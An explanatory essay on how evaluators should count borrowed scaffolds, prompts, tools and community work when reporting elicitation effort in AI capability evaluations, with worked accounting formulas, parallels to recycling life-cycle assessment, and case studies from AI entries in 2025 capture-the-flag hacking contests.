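# Counting Inherited Scaffolds, Prompts and Community Effort in AI Evaluations

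## What evaluators borrow and why they count effort

Elicitation is the work people do to get a trained AI model to perform its best on a task. They rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, wrap it in software that lets it work in many steps, or train it a little further on similar material (fine-tuning). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

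A test score therefore depends on both the model and this work. A model asked to find the fault in a program it cannot run may fail, even if it would manage with a debugger. Anyone who sees only the score cannot tell that failure from real inability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

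Evaluators usually reuse software, prompts and test tasks that other people built, sometimes over many months, and add some work of their own. Anyone estimating the effort behind a score has to decide whether and how to count the hours spent on the borrowed parts.

### The layers of one evaluation

Most borrowing happens in tests of agents, which are models that repeatedly choose an action, get the result and choose again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) recorded where each part of such a test came from. The study ran five models on part of GAIA, a benchmark of 466 tasks that test general-purpose assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Almost everything in the baseline runs was borrowed from others.

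| Layer | What it does | Who built it, in Starace's baseline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Launches, isolates, logs and scores the runs | AISI (the framework is called Inspect) |
| Scaffold | Gives the model instructions and tools and runs its loop of actions | Contributors to inspect_evals, a public library of ready-made tests, following the published ReAct design |
| System prompt | Sets out standing instructions for the model | Contributors to inspect_evals |
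| Tools | Let the model run commands, run Python code and browse the web | AISI, within Inspect |
| Tasks | Supply the questions and attached files | Mialon and colleagues, who created GAIA |
| Scorer | Compares each answer with the known one | GAIA's creators; inspect_evals includes their scorer |

The framework is easy to confuse with the scaffolds it hosts. An evaluation in AISI's *Inspect* consists of a dataset, one or more "solvers" and a scorer, and a solver can be anything from a single model call to a complete scaffold. Inspect also has a bridge for running agents built with other software. A team can therefore run a very good or a very poor scaffold inside the same framework.

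Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the framework an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that a model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The difference matters a good deal when counting hours, because "we reused an existing harness" could refer to a general test runner or to an agent that a team had been tuning for a year. Here, "scaffold" covers both the instructions and the loop.

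Some prompts take less work to create than any other layer, but not all do. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two public examples. The prompt for BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, is about 200 words long and specifies only the format of the answer. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose agent library, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples, a procedure for surveying the facts and making a plan, and a step for replanning. An evaluator can copy either prompt in a second, but the longer one presumably took many drafts to write.

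Sometimes the prompt comes from the developer of the model under test. For the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a prompt from Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the model. CAISI used it to ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Elsewhere in the assessment, CAISI used science questions from New York University, ran the existing Inspect version of an OpenAI science benchmark, and rebuilt in Inspect a set of hacking tasks designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI wrote several other tests itself.

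Borrowed tools need more attention than their simplicity suggests, because they often break when the model changes and someone has to find and fix the problems. As Zhu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's interface accepts only certain characters in a tool's name, and Google's rejects some ways of describing a tool's inputs that others allow. Models without built-in support for tools have to write their requests as text, which the scaffold must then interpret. If the model adds a stray comma, a strict interpreter records a failed action, while a lenient one repairs the request.

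People who never meet the evaluators can contribute a great deal of labour to the task layer. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how inspect_evals grew to more than 70 tests. Volunteers did part of the work in five-week cohorts, each with five to ten engineers under one project manager. They planned how to implement a test from its paper, wrote the code, and checked one another's versions in pairs. The maintainers then compared results with those in the original paper and investigated differences of more than 5%, which were fairly common because papers often omit exact settings. AISI funded the development, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination.

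Hours spent on tasks and scorers serve a different purpose from hours spent on scaffolds, prompts and tools. Porting GAIA lets evaluators test a model on GAIA, but it doesn't improve the model's answers unless it removes a bug that was blocking a better one. A careful tally would list the two kinds of hours separately. Otherwise, a team with an elaborate test and a crude scaffold would appear to have tried very hard to bring out the model's abilities.

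### Whose hours

A cook entering a bread competition spends two hours on her loaf, including half an hour adjusting her aunt's recipe to a new oven. Her aunt spent twenty Sundays working the recipe out. The two hours are **fresh effort**, the time the person being judged spends for this occasion. The half hour is **adaptation effort**, which is part of the fresh effort. The Sundays are **inherited effort**. If the recipe had come from an online forum where hundreds of bakers tried variations, the inherited hours would be **community effort**, and they would include the time spent on flat loaves that nobody posted.

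Fresh effort means the hours evaluators themselves spend on elicitation for the evaluation they are reporting. Starace's fresh effort included writing two more scaffolds, both of which split planning from action, to compare with the borrowed one. Starace also patched Inspect because it could not yet combine Google's built-in search with the other tools, which counts as adaptation effort. Others had already spent hours on the default scaffold and its prompt.

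Inherited effort includes all the effort that went into the borrowed parts before the evaluation began, even the evaluators' own. If AISI tests a new model with a scaffold that its own staff wrote last year, the hours they spent writing it count as inherited.

### Effort, effect and computing

The hours of effort spent on a scaffold have no fixed relation to the points gained. An engineer who notices that the scaffold cuts off the last line of every task can fix it in ten minutes and may raise the score a lot, while another can spend a month on a memory system that adds nothing. The count of effort should include both the ten minutes and the month.

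A technique's effect on scores does not show how much effort it took, though the two are easy to confuse, especially when researchers express effect in impressive units. AISI, for instance, cites research that likens the gains from elicitation to those from a several-fold increase in training compute, but the technique behind such a gain might have taken an afternoon or a year to develop. Effort and effect differ most in failed attempts, which take hours and add no points. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results because they can save the next team from trying the same thing.

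A third quantity, test-time compute, is the computing an agent may use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually cap it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that an agent can use its tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. A failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. An evaluator can raise the cap in a few seconds by changing one number, so raising it adds almost nothing to effort, even though it can cost a lot of money and change the score considerably.

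Token allowance and engineering time interact. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes compaction, in which a scaffold keeps the important parts of a long run as the text accumulates. A large token allowance helps more with compaction than without it, but someone has to spend hours building the compaction method. Choosing the best of many answers also takes both engineering time and tokens, since an engineer writes the selection rule once and every later run generates the extra answers.

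Hours are an imperfect measure of work, and coding agents are making them less accurate. OpenAI reports that AISI's security testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom scaffold for attacking a model's safeguards. A log of the testers' hours would leave out any work Codex did for them.

### Why anyone counts

Counting effort is most urgent in safety testing, where a developer or a government wants to know whether a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring. That depends on how a capable model would have scored with the same elicitation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incapable model always scores low. If a capable model would also score low half the time under hasty elicitation, a low score only doubles the odds that the model lacks the ability. If a capable model would score low just one time in twenty under thorough elicitation, a low score multiplies those odds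 by twenty. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when they stopped.

When evaluators judge whether a capable model had a good chance to show its ability, the hours other people spent on a borrowed scaffold count. That chance depends on how good the scaffold is, whoever wrote it. Hours are still only a rough proxy for quality, and even many hours of work on the wrong problem don't show that the scaffold suits the evaluation.

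Starace points out that when two teams test rival models, each with its own best scaffold, the difference in scores reflects both the models and the scaffolds. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and attributes this to probable differences in system prompt, scaffold and token allowance. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to hold everything except the model constant.

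That is sound advice for separating the model from its equipment, but a shared scaffold does not guarantee equal elicitation. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a fixed scaffold for comparing coding agents from different developers. Hugging Face, however, describes products such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as software that a company designs and optimises together with a particular model. A rival's model placed in the same scaffold inherits hours of work that people spent on a different model's weaknesses. Removing the equipment does not guarantee equal elicitation either. Abbas and colleagues compared models without special elicitation, for consistency, and acknowledge that a plain prompt may suit some models better than others.

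Counting also helps a team decide when to stop. There are too many possible prompts and scaffolds for anyone to try them all, so every elicitation effort ends with something untried. The decision should depend on what the next forty hours are likely to add. Hours already spent, by anyone, matter only for what people learned from them. If a team knows that others have tried its next three ideas without success, it has a reason to stop that it could not find in its own timesheet.

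An evaluator may also want to know what an outsider, such as a criminal group or a hobbyist, could get out of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, quotes one policy under which the resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers wanted more detail on what resources the developer had in mind. AISI likewise notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. They also differ in what they can borrow. A novice who downloads a public scaffold benefits from thousands of hours of other people's work, whereas an evaluator's private scaffold may be unavailable to anyone else. Counting only new hours would make the novice look harmless, while counting every hour behind a private scaffold could make a capability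 look much harder to reach than it is.

### "We spent two weeks on elicitation"

Two hypothetical teams both put this sentence in their reports. Each had one engineer, who worked 80 hours. The first engineer began with an empty file. She wrote the loop, defined the tools, worked out how to interpret the model's requests and decided what to discard when the record of a run grew too long for the model to read. Her first complete run finished on the eighth day, leaving two days for improvements. The second engineer began with a mature scaffold that other people had already spent, say, 1,500 hours building. He had results by the first afternoon and spent the remaining days reading failed runs and fixing the problems he found.

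Both teams spent 80 hours of fresh effort, but the second team's total is 1,580 hours when inherited work is included. If both models score badly on a dangerous task, the second team's result is probably the better evidence that the ability is missing. But a manager estimating how much work the second team's next evaluation will take, with the same scaffold still available, should use the 80 hours and ignore the inherited 1,500. The total for the same two weeks varies greatly with the accounting rules for adding inherited hours or dividing them among several evaluations.

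The 1,500 hours may not all help, either. Some may have gone into workarounds for quirks of older models, and the second engineer may spend part of his two weeks removing them.

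## Four ways to count borrowed work

Suppose an organisation spends 500 hours building a scaffold. Ten teams then use it for one evaluation each, and each team spends 20 hours adapting and tuning it. A competent engineer who knew how the scaffold worked could write an equally good one today in 150 hours. These numbers are invented, but the situation is common. We could defensibly count the hours of elicitation that went into one of those evaluations as 20, 520, 70 or 170.

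*F* is the fresh effort, in hours. For each borrowed part, *H* is the hours people had already spent on it, *N* is the number of evaluations that share it, and *R* is the hours someone would need to rebuild it today. Σ means a sum over all the borrowed parts, though here there is only one.

| Count | Formula | One evaluation | Ten evaluations added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh effort | *F* | 20 | 200 |
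| Cumulative effort | *F* + Σ*H* | 520 | 5,200 |
| Amortised effort | *F* + Σ(*H*/*N*) | 70 | 700 |
| Replacement effort | *F* + Σ*R* | 170 | 1,700 |

People worked 700 hours, 500 on the scaffold and 200 across the ten evaluations. Only the amortised counts add up to that figure, because each of the *N* evaluations is assigned *H*/*N* hours of scaffold work, which sum to *H*. Adding the fresh counts leaves the scaffold out, and adding the cumulative counts includes it ten times. The cumulative total of 5,200 hours is about what ten teams would have spent if each had repeated the whole development alone. The 1,700 hours is the time the teams would need if the scaffold vanished and each rebuilt its own copy.

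The cumulative count of 520 is still correct for a single evaluation, because each evaluation relies on all of the borrowed work, even if the count for that work is split among them. But the ten cumulative counts shouldn't be added together, because the total would include the same work ten times.

The example assumes that every team starts from the original scaffold and does not share its changes. If each team passed its improvements on to the next, the tenth would inherit 680 hours of work, and its cumulative effort would be 700 hours.

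### Dividing a cost does not divide the scaffold

Amortised effort does not measure how thoroughly a team tested a model, because it falls as more teams use the same scaffold. If ten more teams take up the scaffold, *N* rises to 20, each evaluation's share of the 500 hours falls from 50 to 25, and the amortised count drops from 70 to 45, even though the first ten tests have not changed. With 10,000 users, the share would be three minutes and amortised effort would almost equal fresh effort, although every model would still benefit from all 500 hours.

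Estimates of AI training costs raise the same issue. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Their amortised figure for the same chips is $40 million, which covers only energy and the value the hardware lost during the training run. They recommend amortised costs for understanding the economics of training over a long period, and purchase costs for judging how much capital a newcomer would need.

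Equal shares are only a convention. One team may run the scaffold on thousands of tasks and another on five, so their shares could reasonably be proportional to use. Cottier and colleagues do something similar when they charge a training run by the chip-hours it took. For scaffolds, the extra precision is rarely worth the trouble because *H* itself is usually a rough estimate.

### False plateaus

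Evaluators often justify stopping by pointing out that the score has levelled off. Suppose one of the ten teams scores 40% after its 20 hours, then spends another 20 and reaches 40.5%. It can truthfully report that doubling its effort added half a percentage point, and a reader will probably conclude that the model is close to its limit.

Fresh effort has doubled, but cumulative effort has risen by just under 4%, from 520 hours to 540. If the score rises by ten points with every doubling of cumulative effort, without levelling off, the extra 20 hours should add 10 × log₂(540/520), or about 0.54 points. This is roughly what the team saw. To get ten points above its first score, it would need 1,040 cumulative hours, including 540 fresh hours, 27 times as many as it began with.

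For a team that started with an empty file, going from 20 hours to 40 doubles all the work behind the score. A gain of half a point would be a much more worrying sign for that team, either about the model or about how the team used its time.

The team with the borrowed scaffold can still fairly say that another 20 hours of similar work would probably add little, and that may be all it needs to decide when to stop. But it has no grounds for saying the same of a much larger effort, which is the claim that matters for ruling out a dangerous ability.

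Counting cumulative effort can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a real plateau look like too little work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how success probably changes as scaffolding is added for a fixed model and set of tasks. Without a loop or any tools, the agent cannot work. Adding a few basic parts, such as a command line and a way to read and write files, raises success quickly. Success then levels off, and further work on the scaffold mostly improves safety, convenience and ease of extension. The study treats this as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a team that borrows a mature scaffold may start on the plateau, and its half-point gain may reflect a real limit to what scaffolding can do for that model.

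It would also mean that many of the hours behind a commercial scaffold were never elicitation. If 400 of the 500 hours went into menus, permissions and logging, the relevant effort rose from 120 hours to 140, an increase of 17% rather than 4%. A team can make its stopping point easier to judge by reporting the gain from its last block of fresh hours, the inherited hours it started from, and why the remaining runs fail. A team that spends 20 hours rewording a prompt learns little about whether better memory management would help.

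### Shared ancestors, dead code and poor fit

Borrowed parts often contain other borrowed parts. Suppose 300 of the scaffold's 500 hours went into building an older open-source agent and the other 200 into extending it. A team also borrows a browsing tool whose developers spent 100 hours adapting code from the same older agent. Adding the two full histories gives 500 + 400 = 900 inherited hours, but people worked only 300 + 200 + 100 = 600. The cumulative count has to include the older agent's 300 hours only once. Cottier and colleagues took a similar precaution when they left out fine-tuned versions of models that already had their own entry in the data.

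Amortising is more complicated when an ancestor has more users than its descendants, as it usually does. Leaving aside the browsing tool, if 30 evaluations use the older agent in some form and ten of them use the extended scaffold, each of those ten is assigned 300/30 = 10 hours for the agent and 200/10 = 20 hours for the extension. Adding its 20 fresh hours brings its amortised effort to 50 hours. The earlier figure of 70 was too high because it divided all 500 hours among ten users, including the 300 spent on the older agent.

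Obsolete parts, such as workarounds for older models' quirks, are harder to count. If they took 100 of the 500 hours, the cumulative count still includes those hours because it records the work done. The replacement count excludes them because nobody would write that code again.

One could depreciate old hours, as accountants do with machinery. Cottier and colleagues reduce the value of chips each year in line with the growth in computing power per dollar. They count a chip bought a year before training begins at about 72% of its price. Applying that rate to the scaffold would turn 500 hours into 360, but the result would be meaningless because the rate comes from the chip market. Listing the obsolete parts and their hours separately is more informative.

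*H* also exceeds *R* because it includes the hours the original builders spent on attempts that failed. Anyone rebuilding a scaffold whose design they can read will avoid most of those failures. For model training, Cottier and colleagues estimate that development as a whole, including failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for scaffolds, but the estimate suggests that failures can be too large a part of the work to ignore.

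None of the four formulas includes a term for how well the borrowed work suits the task. If an evaluator uses a scaffold built for repairing software to plan laboratory experiments, *H* is still 500. Replacement effort accounts for suitability best, provided that the evaluator defines it relative to the task. A scaffold that adds nothing on a task takes very little effort to replace, because a bare loop would do just as well.

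Even a scaffold that fits may take little work to replace. *Harness Engineering* cites a reported score of about 74% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified for Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. Someone who needed only that score could skip most of the work behind a large commercial product. The minimum work required depends on the model, the tasks and the success rate needed, so *R* is not a fixed property of the scaffold.

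### Rules from recycling

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental burdens of a product from raw material to disposal. Specialists in the field have argued about a similar counting problem since the early 1990s. If a company makes window frames from old drinks cans, the assessor must decide how much of the burden from the original mining to count against the frames.

*Modeling recycling in life cycle assessment* (Ekvall, Björklund and colleagues, 2020) compares twelve methods using a material that passes through three products in turn. It assigns 12 units of burden to producing the virgin material, 4 to each of two rounds of recycling, and 6 to final disposal, for a total of 26. *The search for an appropriate end-of-life formula* (Allacker, Mathieux and colleagues, 2017) tested eleven formulas for the European Commission, including one that assigns every product the full burden of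 virgin production. Here is how that formula compares with three of the twelve methods on the same numbers.

| Rule | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off | 12 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| 50/50 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| Allocation to material losses | 4 | 4 | 18 | 26 |
| Every product carries all virgin production | 16 | 16 | 18 | 50 |

The simple cut-off assigns a company that uses recycled material only the burden of recycling it, and assigns the burden of virgin production to the maker of the first product. Fresh effort similarly counts only the hours a borrower spends adapting the scaffold, but no one counts the hours spent building it. In the scaffold example, the fresh counts from all ten evaluations therefore add up to only 200 hours and leave out the builders' 500. If the builders published their own figure, the record would include all 700 hours.

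The 50/50 rule assigns half the burden of virgin production and disposal to the product that first uses the material and half to the product after which the material is lost. The supplier and the user of recycled material split the burden of recycling it, on the grounds that recycling needs both. Applied loosely to the scaffold, this would leave 250 hours with the builders and give each of the ten borrowers 25 on top of its own 20. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike aluminium, a scaffold can be copied and run by any number of teams at once, and it has no last user who throws it away.

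The formula in the bottom row resembles cumulative effort because it counts virgin production three times when it happened only once. Allacker and colleagues found that none of their eleven formulas was physically realistic both for each product and for the whole chain, so they had to decide which mattered more. Evaluators have to make a similar choice. Cumulative effort describes the work behind one evaluation, but adding it up across several would count shared work more than once. Amortised effort avoids this problem but does not describe what any one model received.

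Amortising also requires knowing *N*, which was a problem for the recycling specialists. Allacker and colleagues preferred a formula based on *n*, the number of products that would use the material in turn. The first product would be assigned (2*n* − 1)/*n*² of the virgin production, the last 1/*n*², and each product in between 1/*n*. For the scaffold, with ten users, the formula assigns 95 hours to the first evaluation, 50 to each of the next eight and 5 to the last. They chose a version of the 50/50 approach instead because, for many products, nobody knew how often the material would be recycled.

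An evaluation team is in the same position. When it finishes the first evaluation with a new scaffold, its amortised effort is 520 hours. The figure falls to 270 after a second team uses the scaffold, and to 70 once ten teams have used it. The team can guess the eventual number of users or count those known so far. A dated count is easier to check. But many users of a public scaffold never tell anyone, so the count will probably be too low and the amortised figure too high.

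The choice of counting rule affects people's incentives. Ekvall and colleagues point out that the cut-off encourages companies to use recycled material but gives them little reason to make products recyclable when disposal does little harm. Allocation to material losses does the reverse. Fresh-only counting likewise favours borrowing but gives builders no credit for sharing their work. Under amortised counting, the builders' figure falls whenever another team adopts their scaffold. Few evaluators probably care enough about these figures to change what they publish, but they could start to care if regulators began comparing them.

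Under some of the recycling rules, the products' shares do not add up to the 26 units. Ekvall and colleagues calculated that a method used for construction products, which gives credit for virgin material that recycling makes unnecessary, accounts for only 20 of them. Allacker and colleagues' proposed formula gives the three products 12.5, 7 and 11, a total of 30.5. The same check is worth making on any published tally of elicitation hours. The amortised hours for a shared part, summed across all the evaluations that use it, should equal the hours people worked on it.

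Ekvall and colleagues brought together companies, researchers and public authorities, who did not agree on a best method. What people needed depended on whether they wanted to set policy, advertise a product or improve a design. Ekvall and colleagues note that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for reporting emissions, often recommends using two methods side by side. Evaluators can do better with very little effort by publishing *F*, *H*, *R* and the known value of *N* separately, so that readers can work out whichever count they need.

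### Matching the count to the question

Life-cycle assessment distinguishes the share of existing burdens that belongs to a product from the change in burdens that results from making it. Amortised effort is a share, with 70 of the 700 hours worked assigned to each evaluation. Fresh effort measures a change. If one team had cancelled its evaluation, that would have saved 20 hours, because the builders had already spent their 500.

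The budget for the next evaluation is therefore 20 hours, plus 150 in reserve if the scaffold's owner might withdraw it. A funder deciding whether the scaffold was worth paying for would compare the 700 hours spent in total with the hours the ten teams would have spent without it. If each team would have repeated the full development, the scaffold saved 4,500 hours. If most would have used something simpler, it saved far fewer, though their results might have been worse.

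Either the cumulative or the replacement count is a reasonable measure of how thoroughly a team tried to bring out a model's abilities. The cumulative count of 520 hours includes failed ideas, dead code and features that never affected a score. The replacement count of 170 hours excludes these, so it is closer to a measure of what the model had to work with. A wide gap between the two counts is a reason to ask how the other 350 hours were spent.

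Using both fresh hours and cumulative hours helps in judging the returns to more work. Fresh hours measure the latest step, and cumulative hours show how large that step was relative to all the work before it.

European regulators count training compute differently for different questions. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose AI, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the same ratio of new to inherited work applied to scaffolds, a team would need to put about 167 hours into the 500-hour scaffold before it counted as a new one.

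*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes a preliminary proposal from the EU's AI Office for modified models that might become powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. If the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold, the office would add the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original. This makes sense because the finished model's risk depends on all the compute behind it, whoever paid for each part.

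### What an outsider would have to spend

The best argument for counting only fresh hours concerns misuse. Suppose the 500-hour scaffold is public, and one of the ten teams finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack after 20 hours of adaptation. A criminal can download the same scaffold without doing any of the 500 hours of work. Reporting that the attack took 520 hours, or about three months of full-time work, would make it sound much harder than it is. The size of *H* is irrelevant here, because the criminal could download the scaffold just as easily if it had taken 50,000 hours to build.

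This holds even for people with very few resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts potential misusers by six attributes, one of which is the equipment and software they already have. The lowest tier, "General", includes consumer devices, open-source software, freely downloadable data and commercially available computing, so everyone in it can get a public scaffold.

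The argument works only if the evaluators started with the same tools as the outsider. A team that spends 80 hours writing a scaffold from scratch, when a better one is free to download, may well underestimate what a criminal could do in 80 hours. If the model fails the test, the fresh count supports a conclusion only about outsiders who would make a similar effort. The failure is weak evidence of what a group prepared to spend 2,000 hours could do.

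Private scaffolds weaken the argument further. An outsider who understands a secret scaffold's design needs about 170 hours, 150 to rebuild it and 20 to adapt it. An outsider who has to rediscover the design may need closer to 520. An employee who can copy the code needs only 20. Zhang places access to proprietary code in a higher tier called "Privileged", and control of one's own custom software in the tier above that, "Dedicated". The time the same attack takes therefore depends on which kind of attacker the evaluators assume.

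Keeping the scaffold secret may also give less protection than one would expect from the 500 hours of development. At an assumed $100 an hour, rebuilding the scaffold would cost $15,000, and repeating the whole development would cost $50,000. Both sums fall within Zhang's "Low" band of financial capacity ($1,000 to $50,000). Zhang draws on an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which fell in that band or below it. A group that could raise the money would still have to find an engineer willing to do the work.

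Skill is a separate obstacle that hours measure badly. The 20 hours in the example are for professional evaluators who have probably adapted many scaffolds before. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher trained in microbiology, who has a university laboratory and several months but little money and almost no experience of AI beyond ordinary chatbots. That person has time for 170 hours of work but may not know what to do when the scaffold crashes. A task that takes an evaluator an afternoon could take them weeks, or they might never finish it. A coding agent might get them past the problem, but evaluators can't tell from their own timesheets. They would have to watch people with that level of skill attempt the adaptation.

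The time an outsider needs can also fall after the test. If someone publishes the private scaffold, or an equally good one, an outsider will need 20 hours instead of 170. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists better scaffolding as an example of an outside change that can call for new safeguards even when the model stays the same. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond by testing again and tightening access. But as Zhang stresses, a developer that has released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take them back. Evaluators of such a model have good reason to assume that any private scaffold will become public, and to report 20 hours as the likely future figure even if an outsider would need 170 today.

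## Evaluations in which the hours were recorded

Evaluators rarely publish how long they worked on elicitation. Two of the few figures available come from a capture-the-flag hacking contest in March 2025, in which teams solved security puzzles and proved each success by submitting a hidden piece of text, the flag. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, opened the contest to AI teams and later published the hours that two of them said they had worked. It also published results from a second contest, in which the agents did much worse.

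### Five hundred hours and seventeen

The first contest, AI vs Human, ran for 48 hours on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. Its 20 challenges were all in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). One entrant was CAI, a scaffold from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, whose team reported about 500 developer-hours of work on it. Another, "Imperturbable", reported 17 hours of work building on Claude Code and EnIGMA, an academic scaffold for hacking contests. EnIGMA extends SWE-agent, an open-source agent for repairing software. CAI and Imperturbable each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as did Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for the contest.

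| Entry | Work by the entrants | Borrowed parts, hours unknown | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours on their own scaffold | Open-source components | 19 of 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | EnIGMA (including SWE-agent) and Claude Code | 19 of 20 |
| Palisade | A contest prompt | Claude Code | 19 of 20 |

Imperturbable's 17 hours are new effort, while most of CAI's 500 are probably inherited, so the two figures can't be compared directly. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) says the team decided to enter after its agent did well on Hack The Box's practice challenges, so most of the scaffold must already have existed. The number of the 500 hours that went into preparing for the contest is unknown and could be fewer than 17.

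On the cumulative count, Imperturbable's total is 17 hours plus the time spent building EnIGMA and Claude Code. If that time exceeded 483 hours, or about twelve weeks of one person's full-time work, Imperturbable's entry had more labour behind it than CAI's reported 500 hours. It almost certainly did, since EnIGMA is a research project built on another, SWE-agent, and Claude Code is a commercial product. An exact total would require the hours for SWE-agent (counted once), EnIGMA's additions and Claude Code, and a way to exclude the work on Claude Code that is unrelated to solving puzzles.

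CAI's total is also incomplete. Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, the project's public code page, credits OpenAI's Swarm library for the original design ideas and lists two borrowed components, LiteLLM for connecting to different models and Phoenix for logging runs. The page dates from after the contest, so CAI may not have used all of these at the time, but 500 hours is still a minimum for its cumulative effort.

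Palisade's entry makes it hard to say what either team's hours added. If Claude Code needed only a prompt to solve 19 challenges, then anyone who already had it could have replaced the rest of Imperturbable's equipment with almost no effort on this set of tasks. The 17 hours may still have improved the agent in ways that 20 challenges could not reveal.

The contest had a low ceiling. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges and a sixth solved 18. (Palisade's list has seven agents, four of which solved 19.) No AI team solved the last challenge, which about 14% of the participating human teams solved, by Anthropic's count. A scaffold much better than the ones that solved 19 would have got the same score unless it also solved that challenge.

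Speed broke the ties, and might have separated the scaffolds better. CAI came first among the AI teams because it submitted its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. However, Anthropic's entry, Claude, started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment. Claude solved 19 challenges and came fourth among the AI teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come first if it had started on time. It seems unwise to attribute CAI's lead to its 500 hours when the lead may have depended on Claude's late start.

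There are other reasons not to read much into the comparison. The teams reported their own hours, and 500 looks like a round estimate. It is unclear whether either team counted time spent on abandoned ideas or on reading about the tools. The teams also chose their own methods, so someone who needed only 17 hours may have been unusually skilled, and might have done just as well starting from something simpler. It is also unclear whether everyone used the same model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best in their benchmarks but do not name the model CAI used in the contest.

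None of this matters much for the narrower conclusion that a team with access to EnIGMA and Claude Code could reach 19 of 20 with 17 hours of its own work. A single example establishes this, provided the team reported its hours honestly. The 17-hour figure is the most useful number in the table for estimating what an outsider could do with existing tools, but it does not show that the next outsider would also need only 17 hours.

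### When the setup did not fit

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse 2025, was much larger, with 8,129 teams and 62 challenges in 11 categories. CAI solved 20 of the 62. Palisade's Claude Code solved five, which Palisade attributes to a setup that was not designed for challenges on external machines.

An agent can often solve cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles using files on its own computer, but many challenges in a broader contest require it to connect to a computer that the organisers run. If it cannot do this reliably, it hardly matters how well the rest of its scaffold manages memory or recovers from errors. The hours of work that went into Claude Code can't have changed much between the two contests, yet the share of challenges it solved fell from 95% to 8%.

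CAI's share fell too, from 95% to 32%, so part of the drop must be due to harder or more varied challenges. But CAI's earlier development happened to suit the second contest, regardless of how many hours it had taken. Its developers had built it to test other people's machines over a network, and had already spent a week running it against Hack The Box's practice machines.

The gap might have been wider if CAI had kept going. Its team stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place with 30 of the 77 available flags (some challenges had several), and it finished 859th as others continued. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that "architectural upgrades" between the contests helped CAI capture more flags in its first three hours than it had in the first contest. This is weak evidence for the upgrades, because the first contest had only 20 flags. The researchers do not say how long the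 upgrades took. They can't have taken more than a few weeks, since the April 2025 paper covers both contests, but CAI's cumulative effort in the second contest is still 500 hours plus an unknown amount.

Together, the contests suggest that borrowed work transfers when the new tasks need the same connections and tools as the old ones, and that a single missing part can cancel most of its value. They don't show that supplying the missing part takes much work. An engineer might have connected Claude Code to the contest machines in an afternoon, and it might then have scored about as well as CAI. As far as the published results show, nobody tried this. A team that reports a poor score from a borrowed scaffold should therefore say how much effort it put into adapting the scaffold and whether the agent could reach everything it needed.

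Anthropic's other contests include several cases of this kind. In PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window. It did far better once it had access to Kali Linux, a free operating system with security tools. In a contest about defending a network, staff held Claude back by accidentally giving it an outdated version of a tool for running commands. On another occasion, Claude could not use one server because logging in started an aquarium animation, which filled the model's memory with text drawings of fish. The automatic summary that followed left out what Claude had been trying to do.

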